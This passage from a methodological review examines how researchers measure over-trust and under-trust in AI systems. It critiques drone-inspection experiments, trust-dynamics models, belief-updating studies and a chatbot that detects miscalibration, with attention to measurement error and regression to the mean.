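The researchers apply the reliance rule to one decision at a time. They assume that people who rely on the system believe it is more accurate than they are. To tell over-trust from under-trust, the researchers then need only the person's choice, the person's accuracy and the system's accuracy.

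They tested the method with 70 people who inspected road images from a simulated drone for potholes, either by eye or by letting the drone do it. In good weather the drone was right 88% of the time, and in bad weather 50%. People in a preliminary test were right 83% and 79% of the time. The weather changed after every eight inspections, and an indicator always showed the drone's current reliability. For half the groups, a message appeared when the current choice and at least one of the previous two went against the rule. It read "This choice might not be a good idea." The table shows how often people inspected the road themselves:

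| Weather | Message | First period | Second period | Third period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good, bad, good | No | 23% | 28% | 26% |
| Good, bad, good | Yes | 19% | 50% | 22% |
| Bad, good, bad | No | 46% | 32% | 63% |
| Bad, good, bad | Yes | 45% | 22% | 71% |

Without the message, people who started in good weather hardly reacted when the drone became unreliable, although the indicator showed the drop in reliability. With the message, they switched to manual inspection far more often and went back to the drone when the weather cleared.

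*Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) reports a similar experiment on over-trust alone. The analysis covers 116 of the 194 participants because the other 78 steered the drone off course and ran out of time. In bad weather, participants inspected manually 22% of the time without a cue, 37% to 42% of the time with a warning sign, a sound or a cartoon face, and 63% of the time with a written message.

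Okamura and Yamada conclude that the cues helped people recalibrate their trust. But people may have just followed the message. It appeared only when they were making the worse choice, so obeying it would produce the same results. Showing some people the message at random times would help separate the two explanations, because people who had learned about the drone should ignore bad hints.

The rule also detects poor choices more reliably than it detects over-trust. Suppose a system is right 60% of the time and a user working alone would be right 80% of the time, but she believes the figures are 55% and 50%. If she relies on the system, the rule classifies this as over-trust, even though she slightly under-trusts the system and badly underrates herself. People may also rely on automation to save time, and the drone's own inspections were faster. Okamura and Yamada acknowledge this and suggest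 adjusting the rule for such benefits.

If researchers apply the rule to each kind of case separately, they correctly find that the bookkeeper under-trusts the chatbot in routine cases in week 1 and over-trusts it in unusual cases in week 8. If they used the chatbot's overall accuracy of 91.5% instead, they would find nothing wrong in week 8. Later methods have made such warnings more selective. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* describes a method that predicts how a cue would affect the user's reliance and uses that prediction to decide when to show it.

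### Trust as a running estimate

Researchers can also model how trust changes from one case to the next. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, treat it as a running estimate based on good experiences (*S*) and bad ones (*F*):

trust = *S* / (*S* + *F*)

Each success adds a fixed amount to *S* and each failure adds a fixed amount to *F*. The starting values represent what the person expected before using the system. Suppose a user starts with *S* = 6 and *F* = 2, so her trust is 75%. A success adds 1 and a failure adds 2, since failures usually affect people more than successes do. If the first case is a failure, her trust falls to 6/10 = 60%. After 90 successes and 10 failures in all, her trust is 96/118, or about 81%, and one more failure lowers it by only about 1 point.

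In the long run, her trust settles at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1 × 2), or about 82%, below the system's true accuracy of 90%. Trust that has stopped changing may therefore still be wrong, and if failures count double, more experience of the same kind won't correct it.

Guo and Yang fitted the model to data from 39 people who each completed 100 trials with simulated drones. Its predictions were typically off by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.10 and 0.14 for two older models. They fitted it only to ratings of trust. The participants also rated the drones' reliability after every trial, and those estimates of accuracy would be better suited to detecting over-trust.

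The researchers sorted people into three types. "Bayesian decision makers" followed the model closely, "oscillators" reported trust that swung widely, and "disbelievers" always reported low trust. *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) found the same types, as did *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (Chung and Yang, 2024). In the 2024 study, 130 people used a threat detector that was right 62% to 70% of the time. Chung and Yang classified 91 of them as Bayesian decision makers, 25 as disbelievers and 14 as oscillators.

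These labels don't show who is well calibrated. Chung and Yang sorted people only by their average trust and by how well the model fitted their ratings. Someone who chose 70% after all 100 trials would fit the model very well and probably count as a Bayesian decision maker, even if she had learned nothing.

Disbelievers may have good reasons too. In the 62% condition, 54 of the detector's 56 "clear" signals were correct, but only 8 of its 44 alarms were genuine, so distrusting the alarms was reasonable. But disbelievers checked the detector's signals in 78% of trials, while Bayesian decision makers checked in 51%. The extra checking did not significantly improve their detection scores, and they scored about 130 points lower on a simultaneous second task. They checked too much under the experiment's scoring, but that doesn't establish what they believed about the detector's accuracy.

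Chung and Yang also tried to predict each person's type from personality and expectations, and were right 70% of the time. Calling all 130 people Bayesian decision makers would have been equally accurate, since 91 of them were. The prediction did identify some disbelievers and oscillators, but it is too weak to replace observing how a person's trust develops.

### Failure to learn or failure to report

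In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, the AI was right on 30% of grammar questions, 60% of travel-planning tasks and 90% of questions about pictures. Participants saw the correct answer after each of the ten trials per task, then estimated the AI's chance of being right next time. Before each task, they also said what they would believe after one right answer and after one wrong one. The researchers used these answers to work out how far each later result should move a person's estimate. On average, estimates moved in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have.

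Beliefs also carried over between tasks. A person who ended one task with an estimate 10 points higher began the next with one 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues' standard of rationality, which is to start afresh on each task, seems too strict because success at one task is some evidence that a system is good in general. Carry-over could explain why the bookkeeper's estimate for unusual cases rose along with her estimate for routine ones.

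Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) found in *The Belief Update Gate* that 67.3% of estimates did not change from one trial to the next. People's estimates moved 0.49 times as far as the benchmark across all trials, but 0.95 times as far in the trials where they changed. The 0.49 average therefore combines many unchanged estimates with a smaller number that moved about as far as they should have.

When users round their reported beliefs, analyzing only the reports that changed can make people look more responsive than they are. Such an analysis therefore can't establish that people learn almost perfectly once they start learning. Suppose a user's real belief rises by 1.5 points after each correct answer from the system, but she reports it in multiples of ten. She starts at 70% and says "70" after each of the next three answers. After the fourth, her belief reaches 76% and she says "80". A researcher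 would record three failures to update and one large overreaction, although her belief rose steadily.

Some people seem not to have learned. Those who never changed their estimates during the 30 trials started about as far from the AI's true accuracy as everyone else, 29.5 points compared with 30.5. By the end of each task, they were still off by 29.5 points on average, while the others were off by 21.1. Being right from the start therefore doesn't explain why their estimates stayed the same, though they may have changed their minds without bothering to move the slider.

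Biswas and colleagues also compared 18 models of how individual estimates change. The model with no updating fitted best in 35.5% of the sequences they could classify. To test these classifications, they simulated data from seven of the models and tried to identify which model had produced each sequence. They were right 60% of the time for the model with no updating, but only 4% to 16% of the time for four of the others. Ten answers per task are too few to identify how one person learns.

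In a long study, researchers could first ask users whether their opinion has changed since last time, then ask for a numerical estimate. A user who says "yes, slightly" but repeats her old estimate is probably rounding.

### Measurement error, thresholds and regression to the mean

Even a careful user's estimates vary from one answer to the next. Suppose they vary around her real belief with a standard deviation of 8 points, and researchers label any gap of more than 10 points as over-trust or under-trust. The researchers would then mislabel about 21% of perfectly calibrated users in any one wave. Over six waves, they would mislabel about 76% of such users at least once, if the errors are independent. Averaging four answers reduces the standard deviation to 4 points and the share of wrong labels to about 1%.

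The benchmark is uncertain too. If researchers tested the chatbot on 100 unusual cases and it got 60 right, the margin of error is about 10 points. The bookkeeper's 30-point gap is much larger than that, but her 3-point gap in routine cases could easily be due to chance.

Under the reliance rule, the bookkeeper's week 8 gap in unusual cases matters because her own accuracy of 80% lies between the chatbot's true accuracy and her estimate of it. Researchers should report how sure they are of this, because with an error of 8 points there is roughly a one in ten chance that her real belief is below 80%.

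Measurement error also creates false improvements. Suppose users' real gaps average zero with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the measurement error also has a standard deviation of 10. People with a measured gap of +20 will have a real gap of about +10 on average, because error inflated many of their scores. When researchers measure them again, their average gap will be about +10 even if nobody has changed, an effect called regression to the mean. If the researchers had given these people a warning in between, the warning would seem to have halved their over-trust.

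Researchers can avoid this by giving the warning to a random half of the people with large gaps and comparing the two halves. Otherwise, they can at least select people using one measurement and use a new one as the starting point.

### Detecting miscalibration during use

Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, tried to detect over-trust and under-trust while people were working. They built a chatbot that keeps two running scores from 0 to 1, one for its own trustworthiness and one for the user's trust. If the scores differ by more than 0.06 to 0.08, depending on the task, the program displays a warning or a reassurance. Fifteen people used it for hiring, financial or legal tasks, while a hidden researcher sometimes added flaws to the answers and recorded those flaws in the program.

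The program logged 144 steps and classified 55 as over-trust, 48 as under-trust and 41 as well calibrated. The researchers could reconstruct each session from the log. In one legal session, for example, a user's trust score fell from 0.88 to 0.65 after an added flaw, which suggests the user had noticed it.

But many of the labels came from the program's design. All 15 sessions opened in "under-trust" before anyone had asked a question. The program started the chatbot's score at 0.925, its underlying model's result on a general knowledge test, while the users' starting scores came from a questionnaire and averaged 0.66, so the two numbers didn't measure the same thing. The program also lowered the chatbot's score before the user had seen the flawed answer, so some over-trust labels lasted only until the user could respond. The user's trust score depended mostly on whether they accepted answers,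 so it mostly measured reliance rather than trust.

The thresholds didn't work as intended either. Ding and colleagues chose the strictest one for legal tasks so that the program would react most often there, but it reacted least often because the gaps were smaller. Across all tasks, a threshold of 0.02 would label 94% of steps as miscalibrated, 0.15 would label 49%, and 0.30 only 9%. The share of miscalibrated steps depends so much on the threshold that it is weak evidence about the users.

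The program also couldn't detect mistakes that the hidden researcher had not recorded, so a user who noticed one and lost trust could appear to under-trust the chatbot. A poor answer caused by a user's own unclear question could count against the chatbot. When the two scores differed, the log did not show which was wrong.

Correcting a flawed answer narrowed the gap between the user's trust and the chatbot's score in all six cases of over-trust. This is only weak evidence that corrections help users, because a correction automatically raised the score, and in three of the six cases the user's trust rose too.

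Regression to the mean may also have made the interventions look more effective than they were. The researchers intervened 21 times with a correction or explanation, and 8 of these interventions came within two steps of a drop in the user's trust, when some recovery was likely anyway. Randomly withholding some interventions would show how much of the recovery they caused.
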